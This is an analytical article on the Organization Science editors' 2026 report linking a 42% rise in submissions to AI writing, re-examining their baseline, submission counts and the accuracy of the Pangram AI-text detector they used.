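# The rise in submissions to Organization Science after ChatGPT and the decline in their writing quality

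## The journal, its review process and the April 2026 report

Organization Science is an academic journal about organizations and the people who work in them. In April 2026 four of its editors reported that submissions had risen 42% since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They also found that the writing had become harder to read, and that by February 2026 most submissions were written at least partly with AI. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attributed nearly all of both the growth and the decline in writing quality to AI-generated text.

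The files of one journal can support a claim like this better than a much larger collection of published papers. Published papers have been selected by editors and usually revised at reviewers' request, so it is hard to tell a change in how researchers write from a change in what editors accept. Organization Science accepts about 8% of submissions, as its editor-in-chief, Lamar Pierce, estimated in the journal's *a midsummer nights dream report* (2024). Its records also include the submissions it does not accept, the editors' decisions and the reviewers' comments. When Gartenberg and colleagues ran an AI detector over the journal's published articles, the vast majority scored as human-written. Part of the contrast with submissions must come from the long delay between submission and print, but anyone who looked only at the published articles would have concluded that very little had happened.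 The records come from only one prestigious journal in one field. Gartenberg and colleagues believe that other journals are seeing the same thing, based largely on conversations with other editors.

### How a manuscript moves through the journal

The Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS), a professional association, publishes Organization Science. The journal takes both statistical and qualitative work from psychology, sociology, economics, strategy and several neighbouring fields.

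An initial submission is a manuscript sent to the journal for the first time. Organization Science's *Submission Guidelines* require authors to upload it with an abstract of at most 250 words and certify that no other journal is reviewing it. A managing editor checks it for plagiarism and other basic problems. It then goes to a deputy editor, a generalist within a broad area of the field, who either rejects it or chooses a senior editor with expertise closer to the topic. The senior editor can still reject it without consulting anyone else. A rejection before the manuscript goes to reviewers is called a desk rejection. In mid-2024, Organization Science took 15 days on average to issue one.

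A manuscript that passes this screening goes to at least two reviewers, and in practice most go to three. Reviewers are academics who volunteer to write a report and recommend a decision. Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. The editor-in-chief and the senior editor, however, see the authors' cover letter, so whoever issues a desk rejection may well know who wrote the manuscript.

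The senior editor weighs the reviewers' reports and then accepts the manuscript, rejects it or sends a revise-and-resubmit, which invites the authors to return a revised version within six months. This invitation is the usual step before acceptance, and manuscripts that receive it have passed the hardest stage. Pierce (2025), in *It's the 2024 Organization Science Annual Performance Report!*, put rejections in the third round at 4%, with none after that. Manuscripts that were not desk-rejected waited 72 days on average for a decision.

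These waiting times affect an argument by Gartenberg and colleagues for trusting submissions as evidence. An author who submits to the journal cannot submit the work elsewhere in the meantime, so the decision to submit reflects what the author believes about its quality. That seems right for a manuscript that took two years to write and then spends months with reviewers. The argument is weaker for one that AI helped draft in a few days, because a desk rejection delays its authors by about two weeks before they can try the next journal.

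### Why a place in the journal is worth so much

For many business-school academics, an article in Organization Science can help decide whether they keep their job. Universities grant tenure, a permanent post, only after a trial period of several years. Many business schools judge a candidate's research in part by counting articles in journals on an approved list. Research-oriented schools use such lists for appointments, promotion, tenure and contract renewals, the accreditation body AACSB reports in *The Limitations of Journal-Based Metrics* (2024). It calls adherence to the lists "a matter of personal survival" for many untenured academics.

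One of the best-known lists is the UTD list, which contains 24 business journals, including Organization Science. The University of Texas at Dallas has used it to rank schools since 2005. According to UT Dallas' *Research Rankings Overview*, each article is worth one point, split equally among its authors. Each school collects the shares of its own authors, so a school that employs two of an article's three authors gets two thirds of a point. The university adds up the points over five years and publishes the top 100 schools.

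The Financial Times keeps a separate list of 50 journals, the FT50. A school's output in those journals determines its research rank, which accounts for 10% of the newspaper's business-school ranking, according to Ethier (2025), in *Financial Times Launches Review Of Research Measure In MBA & EMBA Rankings*. The newspaper revised the list on 29 April 2026, two days after the editors' report came out. It dropped three journals, added three others and kept Organization Science, according to BlueSky Thinking's *Business Research After FT50 Reshuffle And MIT Sloan Management Review closure* (2026). Commenting on the change in Organization Science's newsletter post *Lists, Editors, and Jeff Buckley*, Pierce wrote that schools are "just silly enough" to deny someone tenure because a journal has fallen off a list. He also cited a job-market spreadsheet on which 99% of entries agreed that Organization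 Science is an "A" journal, the top category.

*An A Is an A* (Aguinis, Cummings and colleagues, 2020) describes hiring committees and tenure panels that discuss how many A's a candidate has and how many are needed, and give less weight to what the articles contribute. Some schools also pay per article, some cut the teaching load of productive researchers, and many American universities add summer pay worth between one and three ninths of a salary. Aguinis and colleagues concede that nobody has systematically studied the extent of list-counting, and they rely on the existing literature and their own experience of running departments and associations. *The AI Deluge Upending Academia* (2026), published by the University of Oregon's Lundquist College of Business, where one of the authors of the editors' report works, puts the cash bonuses at $20,000 to $60,000 per top-tier publication in some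 regions. The report's main text mentions bonuses but gives no amounts.

Universities count publications partly because the people who decide on tenure often cannot judge the work themselves, according to *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay in Organization Science by the same four editors. A management scholar may struggle with an accounting paper, and the case then goes from the department to a school-wide committee, the provost and the president, each further from the subject than the last. The editors argue that counts worked tolerably well as long as a top publication took years of effort, because the number then reflected quality to some extent. Pierce said in an interview for WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* that many public universities also count publications to guard against biased judgements of people's work.

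These incentives were in place long before ChatGPT, and the UTD list is 17 years older, so they cannot by themselves explain a rise that came after 2022. The editors propose that a new tool made manuscripts easy to produce while the reward for publishing them did not change.

### The report and its authors

All four authors help to run the journal. Claudine Gartenberg of the Wharton School and Alex Murray of the University of Oregon are senior editors, Sharique Hasan of Duke University is a deputy editor, and Pierce, of Washington University in St. Louis, is editor-in-chief. The four make up the journal's AI Task Force, which Hasan chairs. Pierce's term began on 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out (Miller, 2022, *Lamar Pierce named editor-in-chief of Organization Science*). Comparing the journal before and after ChatGPT is therefore nearly the same as comparing it before and after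 the change of editor.

Murray traces the idea to a meeting in Hong Kong, where journal editors were struggling to describe a new kind of manuscript that looked like a paper but turned out on a second reading to contain very little. Joel Baum of the University of Toronto calls these manuscripts "research-shaped objects", according to Lundquist College of Business. Pierce told WashU that editors at other journals had the same impression but that nobody had hard evidence.

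The journal published the report online on 27 April 2026 as an editorial. According to its printed dates, it was received, revised and accepted all on 2 April, so it did not go through the months of double-blind review described above. Its authors collected comments beforehand, and they mention that nearly every reader questioned whether they were really measuring writing quality. They thank eight people by name, three of whom (Seth Carnahan, Andrew Nelson and Shirley Tang) also appear on Organization Science's *Editorial Board* page. Pangram, the company whose AI detector supplies the central measurement, gave the project research credits and technical support. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but the report received less outside scrutiny before publication than an ordinary article in the same issue.

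The authors used AI themselves and disclosed it. They used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to help write the scripts that merged the data, calculated the readability scores and drew the figures, and they reviewed the code. They also used the Claude chatbot to outline the discussion section and smooth out awkward phrasing, and the writing assistant Grammarly for light copyediting. Pierce announced the report to colleagues in *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*, describing the four authors as "avid users of AI" who were making no judgement about whether others should use it. They write, however, that AI-based writing is "flooding" the journal with low-quality papers.

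### The data and the main claims

Gartenberg and colleagues analysed all 6,957 initial submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, written by 11,887 authors. For most of these, they scored only the abstract for AI use. They also analysed 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers. These are the 79% of reviews that reviewers typed into the journal's online system; the rest were PDF files, which cannot be downloaded from the system in bulk. The nearly two years before ChatGPT's release serve as a baseline, because a sound detector should find almost no AI writing in that period. For submission counts and readability, they used data going back to 2013. INFORMS's privacy rules allowed them to publish only aggregated results, so outsiders cannot rescore the manuscripts.

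The report gives differences in writing quality in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for how far a value lies from the average relative to the spread of the data. On a test with an average of 70 and an SD of 10, a score of 57 is 1.3 SD below average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about nine in ten are higher than that.

Much of the rest of the analysis uses regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. A regression with fixed effects compares cases only within the same group. With fixed effects for the manuscript, for example, the authors compare an AI-written review with another review of the same manuscript, so the quality of the manuscript cannot explain the difference between the two. Fixed effects do not control for differences within a group. With fixed effects for the editor, the authors compare manuscripts that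 the same editor handled, which may still differ in topic, method and author.

The main claims of Gartenberg and colleagues are these:

- Submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, and the main cause is AI use, ahead of any growth in the field or in the journal's reputation.
- The writing has become worse. The average abstract's score on Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula on which higher means easier, was 1.28 SD lower in January 2026 than in January 2021.
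- Editors reject manuscripts with a lot of AI writing more often than others. The authors who are most likely to use AI, namely newcomers and teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries, gain nothing from it in review.
- More than 30% of reviews now involve some AI. AI-written reviews are harder to read than human ones, and they dwell more on theory and less on data.
- Career incentives add to the surge. AI-written submissions grew more at schools that had stepped up their publishing in the listed journals after the UTD list appeared.

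## What the 42% increase measures

The 42% is a rise in the number of manuscripts submitted, but some news outlets reported it as a rise in AI use. Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) opened with the claim that AI use in submissions had "jumped up 42 per cent" since November 2022, though it later quoted the editors' sentence about submission volume. Telecom Live made the same error in its headline, *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%*. AI use grew far more than that, from almost nothing before ChatGPT to more than half of submissions by February 2026. The rise in manuscripts is also easy to confuse with another 42%, the share of abstracts submitted since ChatGPT's launch in which the editors' detector found more than minimal AI writing.

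### The two periods

Gartenberg and colleagues found that Organization Science received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Each of these 23-month periods contains one December, which matters because the journal stops taking submissions for two weeks around the new year (Organization Science, 2025).

The earlier period covers the 11 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the 12 months after. Gartenberg and colleagues nevertheless describe the period as "before ChatGPT, but after peak-COVID".

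The editors do not seem to have corrected this. The Wharton School's copy of Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), downloaded on the day of publication, has the same dates and label as the final version in the May–June issue. The journal's web page for the paper showed no correction notice in June. In their follow-up essay in Organization Science, the editors repeat that submissions are up 42% "since the launch of ChatGPT", and WashU and Lundquist College of Business use the same figure.

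Either the baseline's label or its dates must be wrong. If the dates are right, the baseline includes a year in which authors already had ChatGPT. Any AI-driven growth in that year would have raised the baseline, so 42% would understate the rise from the level before ChatGPT. The dates may instead be a misprint for January 2021 to November 2022, which is also 23 months and ends as ChatGPT appeared. The 42% would then compare submissions before and after ChatGPT, but the baseline would include 2021, when the pandemic was probably still pushing submissions up. That would also make the later rise look smaller than it would against an ordinary year.

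The journal's other published counts allow a rough check. All calculations from here on are ours, not the editors'. Of the report's 6,957 initial submissions, 4,715 arrived after the launch, so 2,242 arrived between January 2021 and November 2022. If those 2,242 were the baseline, a 42% rise would require about 3,180 submissions between January 2024 and November 2025. A December 2023 newsletter post reported 1,238 original submissions for that year (Organization Science, 2023). Subtracting 3,180 and 1,238 from 4,715 leaves fewer than 300 manuscripts for December 2022, December 2025, January 2026 and February 2026 together. That is about 73 a month, compared with an average of 138 from January 2024 to November 2025. Even with the winter break, a drop that large is hard to believe.

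So if the newsletter and the report count original submissions in the same way, the dates are probably right and the label wrong. In that case, 2022 was a quiet year, with fewer than 90 submissions a month, and the monthly number in 2024–25 was roughly 50% higher or more.

### A lower estimate

A simpler method is to compare the monthly rate of all submissions in the data before and after the actual launch date. The data include 2,242 submissions from the 23 months before the launch, about 97 a month, and 4,715 from the 39 months after it, about 121 a month. By this measure submissions rose by about 24%, little more than half the published 42%.

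The gap comes mainly from the choice of months. The earlier average includes 2021, with its pandemic submissions, while the editors' baseline excludes that year. The later average includes 2023, when the surge had only begun. The journal received 1,238 original submissions that year, or about 103 a month, just 6% above the average for 2021 and 2022. Without 2023, the average after the launch is about 129 a month and the rise is 32%. The winter break also lowers the estimate, because the 39 months after the launch include four Decembers, while the 23 months before it include only one. That effect is probably no more than a percentage point or two, since an author who misses the deadline can submit in January.

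The 24% figure better measures how much the journal's monthly submissions have grown, on average, since ChatGPT came out. The 42% figure is closer to how far submissions had risen by 2024 and 2025. Its baseline includes the first year after the launch, which matters when it is quoted as the rise "since the launch".

The increase was also uneven over time. Summarising the editors' essay in *Easy is Overrated*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport describes a rapid increase that began in 2023. That fits a comparison with 2022, when submissions were low, but 2023 looks unremarkable beside the average of the two preceding years. Pierce reports that initial submissions rose by 22% in 2024, which implies about 1,510 for the year, or 126 a month. The remaining 15 months after the launch, nearly all of them in 2025 and early 2026, averaged about 131. The journal was still receiving more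 manuscripts each year, but growth seems to have slowed after 2024.

### Growth before ChatGPT

Gartenberg and colleagues plot monthly submissions from January 2013 to the end of 2025. They acknowledge that submissions were climbing before ChatGPT and attribute that earlier growth to career incentives. *From the Editor*, a 2015 editorial in the journal, reported a "steady increase in submissions over the years" and a total of 765 new manuscripts in the latest twelve months, about 64 a month. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Gautam Ahuja, Pierce's predecessor as editor-in-chief, wrote in *Demystifying Organization Science* (2022) that submissions had "grown significantly" and were placing a heavy load on reviewers.

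The report's readability data suggest similar submission numbers for the earlier years. They include 8,532 abstracts from January 2013 up to the launch. Subtracting the 2,242 submissions from 2021 and 2022 leaves about 66 a month for 2013 to 2020. The true number is probably a little higher, because the data leave out some manuscripts. Either way, the 97 a month in 2021 and 2022 was about 50% more than the journal had received in the middle of the previous decade.

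Part of the increase continues earlier growth. Submissions rose from 64 to 97 a month over seven or eight years, or about 6% a year. The midpoints of the editors' two periods are two years apart, so the old trend alone would have produced a rise of about 12%, more than a quarter of the 42%. For the lower estimate of 24%, the midpoints are two and a half years apart, and the trend would have produced a rise of about 16%, two thirds of the total. These allowances are generous, because the trend is measured up to years when the pandemic had inflated submissions.

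### The comparison with the pandemic

Gartenberg and colleagues put the increase in submissions during COVID-19 at 20%, "half the size of the AI effect". They do not say which months they compared for the 20%, so they may have measured the two increases differently. The pandemic increase is nearly as large as the 24% estimate of the later increase. They also call the 42% increase an "AI effect", which presupposes that AI caused it.

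Submissions to the journal rose by a fifth during the pandemic without a new writing tool, but the later increase has lasted longer. If submissions in 2022 were as low as the published counts imply, the pandemic surge had largely faded within two years of its start. Submissions in 2025 and early 2026 were still above the already high level of 2024.

### Other explanations for the rise

Gartenberg and colleagues name three alternatives to AI: reduced backlogs, more productive scholars and the journal's reputation.

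A backlog would presumably consist of projects that the pandemic delayed and authors finished later. Submissions should then rise and fall again as the delayed work runs out. A backlog might explain some of the growth in 2023, but it doesn't explain well why submissions were still increasing in 2025, five years after the pandemic began, although some field studies do take that long.

The evidence that the journal's reputation contributed to the increase is stronger than the editors' brief mention of it suggests. The change of editor nearly coincided with ChatGPT's launch, and early in 2023 Pierce told authors through Organization Science that he expected to cut review times and the number of review rounds. By August, Organization Science (2023) had reported that 99% of papers submitted in January and February received a decision by 19 June, and that those sent to reviewers waited 67 days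 on average. The journal publicised these numbers through its newsletter and academic mailing lists. It also appointed an outreach editor for Asia and the Pacific, whose account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat had over a thousand subscribers by mid-2024.

Organization Science's *A Midsummer Night's Dream Report* (2024) reported that first-round submissions were up 22% on the same period of 2023. Pierce hoped that the rise reflected "authors' recognition that we'll provide a fast and fair process", along with the quality of the editorial team. Less than two years later, he and his co-authors attributed it mainly to AI. They had good reason to change the explanation, because by then they had scored the manuscripts with an AI detector, but the submission count alone was equally compatible with both explanations.

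The mid-2024 report also highlighted a rise in the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles, from 4.1 to 4.9. The new figure can't have contributed much to the growth in submissions in the first half of 2024, because it came out only around the middle of that year, but it may have attracted authors later.

Journals that did not change their editor or speed up their reviews offer a test of the reputation explanation. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, the submission system that Organization Science uses, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) that journals on the system made 43% more decisions on submissions in 2025 than in 2022. If so many journals grew by a similar amount, Organization Science could have grown as it did without a better reputation, though its reforms may still have contributed.

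Productivity is harder to separate from AI because the two explanations partly overlap. The total number of manuscripts is not enough to tell whether more people are submitting or the same people are submitting more often. A larger total also does not necessarily mean more research. Murray told Lundquist College of Business that a researcher with five studies has an incentive to divide them into two or three papers, and that AI makes this more efficient. Researchers can also use AI to write code or search the literature and then write the paper themselves. Such papers would add to the count and be partly the result of AI, but a detector that looks only at the writing would classify them as human.

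The number of researchers may have grown too, especially in countries where business schools are expanding. Gartenberg and colleagues repeated their analysis of schools without mainland China and Hong Kong because the numbers of researchers and submissions there were growing fast, but they did not make a similar adjustment to the 42%. Dividing each year's submissions by the number of active management scholars would show how much of the rise comes from a larger field, but the report does not include this figure.

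The submission count is good evidence against a brief post-pandemic wave, and the earlier trend was too slow to account for the full 42% increase. But the count can't separate the effect of AI from that of a growing profession or a journal that had become more attractive to authors. Dahl reaches the same conclusion about the much larger ScholarOne data: "The data can't tell us which explanation is doing more work." In their follow-up essay, the editors nevertheless describe their analyses as "unambiguous" in showing that AI drove the rise. The evidence for that claim has to come from the AI scores, which show that submissions with little or no AI writing fell while the others increased.

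## How AI writing was detected and which manuscripts made up the rise

The AI scores come from Pangram 3.1, a detector that estimates from the text alone how much AI shaped the writing. Pangram released it in January 2026. Gartenberg and colleagues ran it on the abstract of every initial submission since January 2021, using research credits from the company.

### How Pangram 3.1 scores a text

Pangram 3.1 is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Its training begins with human-written texts, such as essays, books, news articles and scientific papers. An AI model writes a counterpart to each text, which Emi and Spero (2024), two of Pangram's developers, call a synthetic mirror. A human restaurant review, for example, gets an AI restaurant review, so the classifier can't succeed by learning that one topic or format is typical of AI. The developers then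 look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI and train it again on those texts and their mirrors.

Older versions of Pangram distinguished only between human and AI text. Since version 3.0, Pangram has used a method from *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) for measuring how much AI has edited a human draft. The researchers took human texts from before ChatGPT and had three AI models edit them according to 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" or "Make it more descriptive". They then measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One of their measures converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between the lists. Scores range from 0 for an untouched human text to 1 for a fully AI-written one. Three people with long experience of AI text also judged which version was more heavily edited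 in 100 pairs, and their choices agreed moderately well with the measure.

When someone uses the detector, it has no original to compare with the edited text, so it has to estimate the distance between the two from traces in the edited wording. Some of these traces are quite crude. In texts from the EditLens collection, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026).

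A detector can flag a human text as AI (a false positive) or miss an AI text (a false negative). Pangram penalises false positives more heavily during training and also shifts the finished classifier's output towards "human". As a result, false positives are one fifth as likely as false negatives, according to the detector's technical description, *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

The detector splits a long text into windows of about 400 words and scores each one. For full manuscripts, Gartenberg and colleagues averaged the window scores, giving longer windows more weight. Abstracts have at most 250 words, so each fits in one window and gets one score.

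### Why 30% does not mean 30% of the words

A score of 30% can mean that the detector found a modest amount of AI editing, or that it found signs of heavy AI use but was unsure about them. The reason lies in how the classifier arrives at the number. The best models of Thai and colleagues divide AI involvement into four levels and give each level a probability. The score is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. If the levels stand for 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and their probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the score is

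s = ⅓p₂ + ⅔p₃ + p₄.

An abstract would score 0.33 if the classifier assigned a 100% probability to the second level, light editing. It would also score 0.33 if the classifier assigned a two-thirds probability to its being entirely human and a one-third probability to its being entirely AI-written. The technical description of Pangram 3.1 doesn't specify the number of levels or the exact formula, but Gartenberg and colleagues also describe an abstract's score as a blend of confidence and extent.

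*Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide* (Spero, 2026) describes the score as the magnitude of AI assistance, with separate outputs for the fraction of a document that is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. Even a perfectly confident score would not measure the share of words written by AI. When an AI model rewrites a paragraph, every sentence may keep the author's idea in new wording, so there is no separate set of AI words to count. The fractions are useful for a manuscript with dozens of windows, but less so for an abstract with a single window, where there is little to divide.

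### The four AI bands

Gartenberg and colleagues sorted the abstracts into four bands. The counts below cover the 4,715 initial submissions after ChatGPT's launch; we calculated the shares and monthly averages.

| AI score | The editors' interpretation | Submissions | Share | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | Little or no AI writing | 2,754 | 58% | 71 |
| 15–30% | Collaboration, with the author doing most of the creative work | 771 | 16% | 20 |
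| 30–70% | AI has substantially more control | 717 | 15% | 18 |
| Above 70% | Mainly AI-generated | 473 | 10% | 12 |

The editors describe the cut-offs as judgement calls and report similar findings with other cut-offs. The outer two have some outside support from *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, in which an openly available version of EditLens classes scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and scores in between as AI-edited. That scheme has no cut-off corresponding to the 30% line.

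An example from Pangram suggests that the editors' descriptions of the upper bands are too severe. The company had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. Asked to clean it up for submission to a literary journal, ChatGPT produced a paragraph that scored 0.52, which version 3.0 of the detector labelled "lightly edited". The editors would have put it in the 30–70% band. When asked for more vibrant language, ChatGPT produced a paragraph that scored 0.79 and was labelled "moderately edited", but the editors would have counted it as mainly AI-generated. Version 3.1 may score these paragraphs somewhat differently.

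Thiel (2026), an associate professor at EDHEC Business School, makes a similar objection to the 30–70% band in *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review*. He argues that authors can work out an argument themselves and leave only the prose to AI. Researchers who do not write easily in English have a particular reason to do so. Because the detector analyzes only the prose, it would put them in the same band as authors who let AI supply the argument. The bands are therefore better evidence of how much AI changed the writing than of who developed the argument.

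A low score does not rule out AI use either. The editors disclosed that they used AI to help write their report, which scored only 8.8%. They revised the text extensively by hand and attribute much of that score to an AI-written description of their readability measures.

### How accurate the scores are

Gartenberg and colleagues rely mainly on *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) for the accuracy of their detector, Pangram. The two economists collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Pangram flagged only one in a thousand human passages at a cut-off as low as 0.1, and none at 0.5 or above. It missed between 0.5% and 4% of the AI passages, depending on the model and the cut-off. Of the types of passage tested, blog posts were closest in length to an abstract, at about 200 words. With the best cut-off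 for blogs, Pangram flagged no human posts and missed at most 1% of the AI ones.

This is good evidence about scores near 0 and 1, but not about scores in between. Every passage was either fully human or fully AI-written, and the six genres, which ranged from novels to résumés, included no academic writing. Jabarian and Imas also tested an older version of Pangram, since their paper appeared in August 2025, about four months before Pangram 3.0 introduced the current type of score. Thai and colleagues found that the older Pangram nearly always gave a score close to 0 or 1, even for texts that AI had only polished. Gartenberg and colleagues argue that a newer model should be more accurate. They may well be right, but the 2025 test could not show whether a score of 0.25 or 0.5 means what they take it to mean.

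Pangram's tests of its own detector include academic writing. In those tests, Emi and colleagues report, version 3.1 wrongly flagged 0.03% of nearly 63,000 human-written academic texts in English and missed 0.00% of about 48,000 AI-written ones, rounded to two decimal places.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, independently tested a later version of Pangram, 3.3.2, in June 2026. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages, which were about 500 words long and a third of them scientific, and caught all 297 passages that AI models had written from a short, plain prompt. Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations overall and 25% of the scientific ones. An academic could produce such text without meaning to evade detection, by giving a chatbot a few earlier papers and asking it to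 match their style. Some AI-written abstracts have probably ended up in the lowest band for this reason.

#### The years before ChatGPT

The editors' most relevant check uses the journal's own abstracts from the 23 months before ChatGPT. Gartenberg and colleagues report that nearly all of them were classified as human, apart from "some idiosyncratic noise". They do not say how much noise, but it can be estimated from their counts of rejected manuscripts in each score band over the whole study period. Subtracting the rejections after ChatGPT's launch leaves 1,952 rejected manuscripts from before it, about 87% of all submissions in those 23 months. Of these, 1,852 scored below 15%, 90 between 15% and 30%, ten between 30% and 70%, and none higher.

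About 5% of the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored above the editors' lowest cut-off. That is far more than the company's error rate for academic writing, perhaps because the company counts an error only when a text gets the wrong label, and a human text can score somewhat above 15% and still be labeled "human". Some of the high scores may also come from actual use of writing software. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, used a different detector on a medical journal and found that it flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles before AI writing tools became popular. They think most of these were errors but mention older grammar checkers, translation software and paraphrasing tools as possible causes.

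The noise mostly affects the 15–30% band. If human abstracts kept scoring this way after ChatGPT's launch, up to about 130 of the 771 submissions in that band, or one in six, contained no AI writing. The same calculation gives about 15 of the 717 in the 30–70% band and none of the 473 above 70%, so detector error can't explain the growth of the upper two bands.

#### Authors who are not native speakers

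Earlier research found that AI detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers of English more often than native writers. Gartenberg and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing the scores of abstracts from before ChatGPT by where their authors worked. Almost all the scores were low, regardless of location. This is a sensible test because AI use is unlikely to explain any difference in those years, although an author's workplace is only a rough guide to their first language.

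*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) lists fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in the May 2026 version, which implies that earlier versions made more. Judging by the editors' check, there can't have been many such false positives among the journal's abstracts.

Even a correct score can mislead readers about authors who use AI for language help. In late 2025 Pangram published its scores for the peer reviews of a large AI conference, and some reviewers looked up their own. One had written five reviews in Chinese and translated them with ChatGPT. The detector classed two as heavily edited, two as moderately edited and one as lightly edited. Another reviewer had used AI to smooth the English, and the detector classed all of that reviewer's reviews as fully human. Both results may be correct, because translation replaces every word and smoothing may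 change only a few. A management scholar who drafts in Chinese or Portuguese and translates with AI may therefore score as high as someone who had AI write the whole text.

Later studies will not be able to compare their scores directly with the editors'. Version 3.3 of Pangram changed the scale, counting all scores up to 0.25 as human, and Pangram 4 has since replaced it. The company reports that Pangram 4 produces 14 times fewer false positives and misses six times fewer AI texts than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Anyone continuing the editors' series would have to rescore the old abstracts.

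### What "a majority" means

Gartenberg and colleagues write that by February 2026, the last month in the data, the majority of submissions used AI in their writing "to some degree", meaning that more than half of that month's abstracts scored above 15%. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's launch, 1,961 of 4,715 abstracts (42%) did. That share is lower because it includes the early months, when few authors used the new tools. Only a tenth of submissions since the launch scored above 70%, so neither figure means that AI wrote most of the papers. The editors still call the growth of the above-70% group the most striking trend in their data.

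The majority may be narrow. The editors graph the monthly shares but do not give the exact figure for February. At recent rates, the journal would have received only about 130 manuscripts that month. If the detector still puts 5% of human abstracts above the cut-off, an observed share of 52% would correspond to a true share of about 49%.

Missed AI use makes the measured share too low, and this error is probably larger than the one in the other direction. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector, tested an openly available EditLens model on human texts that AI had polished to different degrees. The model caught 65% of texts with major polishing, 13% with minor polishing and 8% with extremely minor polishing. The threshold in that test was probably stricter than the editors' 15%, so Pangram may have caught more of the journal's lightly polished abstracts. Wolfrath and colleagues'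 detector flagged only six of 15 medical articles whose authors had disclosed using AI in the writing. If many authors in Organization Science use AI only to tidy sentences, the share of manuscripts with any AI in the writing passed one half some time before February 2026.

### Abstracts and full manuscripts

Authors may treat the abstract differently from the rest of a manuscript. Some will write the paper themselves and have AI summarise it, while others will have AI draft long sections but take special care over the abstract because editors read it first.

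Gartenberg and colleagues checked this with 230 full manuscripts: 104 with abstract scores below 30%, 49 between 30% and 70%, and 77 above 70%. They scored the introduction, theory, methods, results, discussion and conclusion of each. They kept to this sample because processing all the full texts and reviews would have cost another $10,000.

When the abstract scored above 70%, the rest of the paper usually scored high too. Scores were highest in the introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion, but the methods and results sections also showed considerable AI use. Papers with low or moderate abstract scores also had "high levels of AI usage throughout", even though the abstracts in the lowest group averaged only 12%. There were exceptions in both directions, including some papers with a high-scoring abstract and a body that scored much lower.

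The editors conclude that abstracts are a reasonable proxy for full manuscripts in aggregate. That seems right for the rise over time. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, used a statistical method that estimates the AI content of groups of papers rather than individual papers. They found an upward trend across 5.2 million papers, mostly using abstracts, and found it again in about 165,000 full texts.

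The abstract seems to be a poor guide to how much AI writing a paper contains. If papers with low-scoring abstracts often contain a lot of AI writing, then not all of the 2,754 submissions in the lowest band are human-written. We can't estimate how many are from this sample, because it deliberately includes too many high-scoring papers and its lowest group combines the 0–15% and 15–30% bands. A random sample of a few hundred papers from the lowest band alone would be enough to estimate the number, and would take fairly little work.

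### Extra papers or the same papers written with AI

Gartenberg and colleagues write that heavily AI-generated manuscripts "account for nearly all" of the growth in submissions. They argue that the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT appeared, while the other three bands grew enough to offset that fall and produce the entire increase.

The numbers fit that pattern. The editors do not give band counts for the two periods behind their 42% figure, so this calculation compares the full periods before and after the launch. Before the launch, the journal received about 97 submissions a month, of which at most 97 were in the lowest band. After the launch, that band averaged 71 a month, while the three higher bands together grew from close to zero to about 50 a month, for a net gain of about 23.

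The breakdown by AI score shows which bands papers fell into after ChatGPT's launch, but not how many papers would have been submitted without AI. Suppose a team had planned since 2021 to submit a paper in 2024, and did so on schedule but asked ChatGPT to rewrite the abstract. The paper would move from the lowest band to a higher one without changing the total number of submissions. A paper that exists only because AI made it quick to write would add to that total, but the detector would give it the same kind of score as the first paper.

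How many of the 50 papers a month are extra depends on how many submissions the journal would have received without AI. These are four possibilities, in rounded monthly averages:

| What would have happened without AI | Submissions without AI | Extra papers due to AI | Papers that would have come anyway but now use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions would have grown just as much | 121 | 0 | 50 |
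| Growth would have continued at its earlier rate of about 6% a year | 113 | 8 | 42 |
| Submissions would have stayed at their 2021–22 average | 97 | 23 | 27 |
| Submissions would have fallen to the present level of the lowest band | 71 | 50 | 0 |

All four cases would produce the same AI scores. The third row matches the editors' conclusion that AI caused nearly the whole rise, since it assumes that nothing else would have changed the number of submissions. The last row is an extreme case, but submissions could have fallen somewhat from the 2021–22 average without AI, because that average includes pandemic submissions.

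Many authors probably changed how they write, since the number of papers in the lowest band fell by about 27 a month. These authors might have stopped submitting to the journal for some other reason, but the editors' graph shows that the fall began immediately after ChatGPT came out, and it is hard to think of another reason that fits that timing. If they switched to AI, they account for roughly half of the papers above 15%. The figures for the first year also suggest a switch, because the higher bands were already growing in 2023, yet the journal's total was only about 6% above the average for the two previous years.

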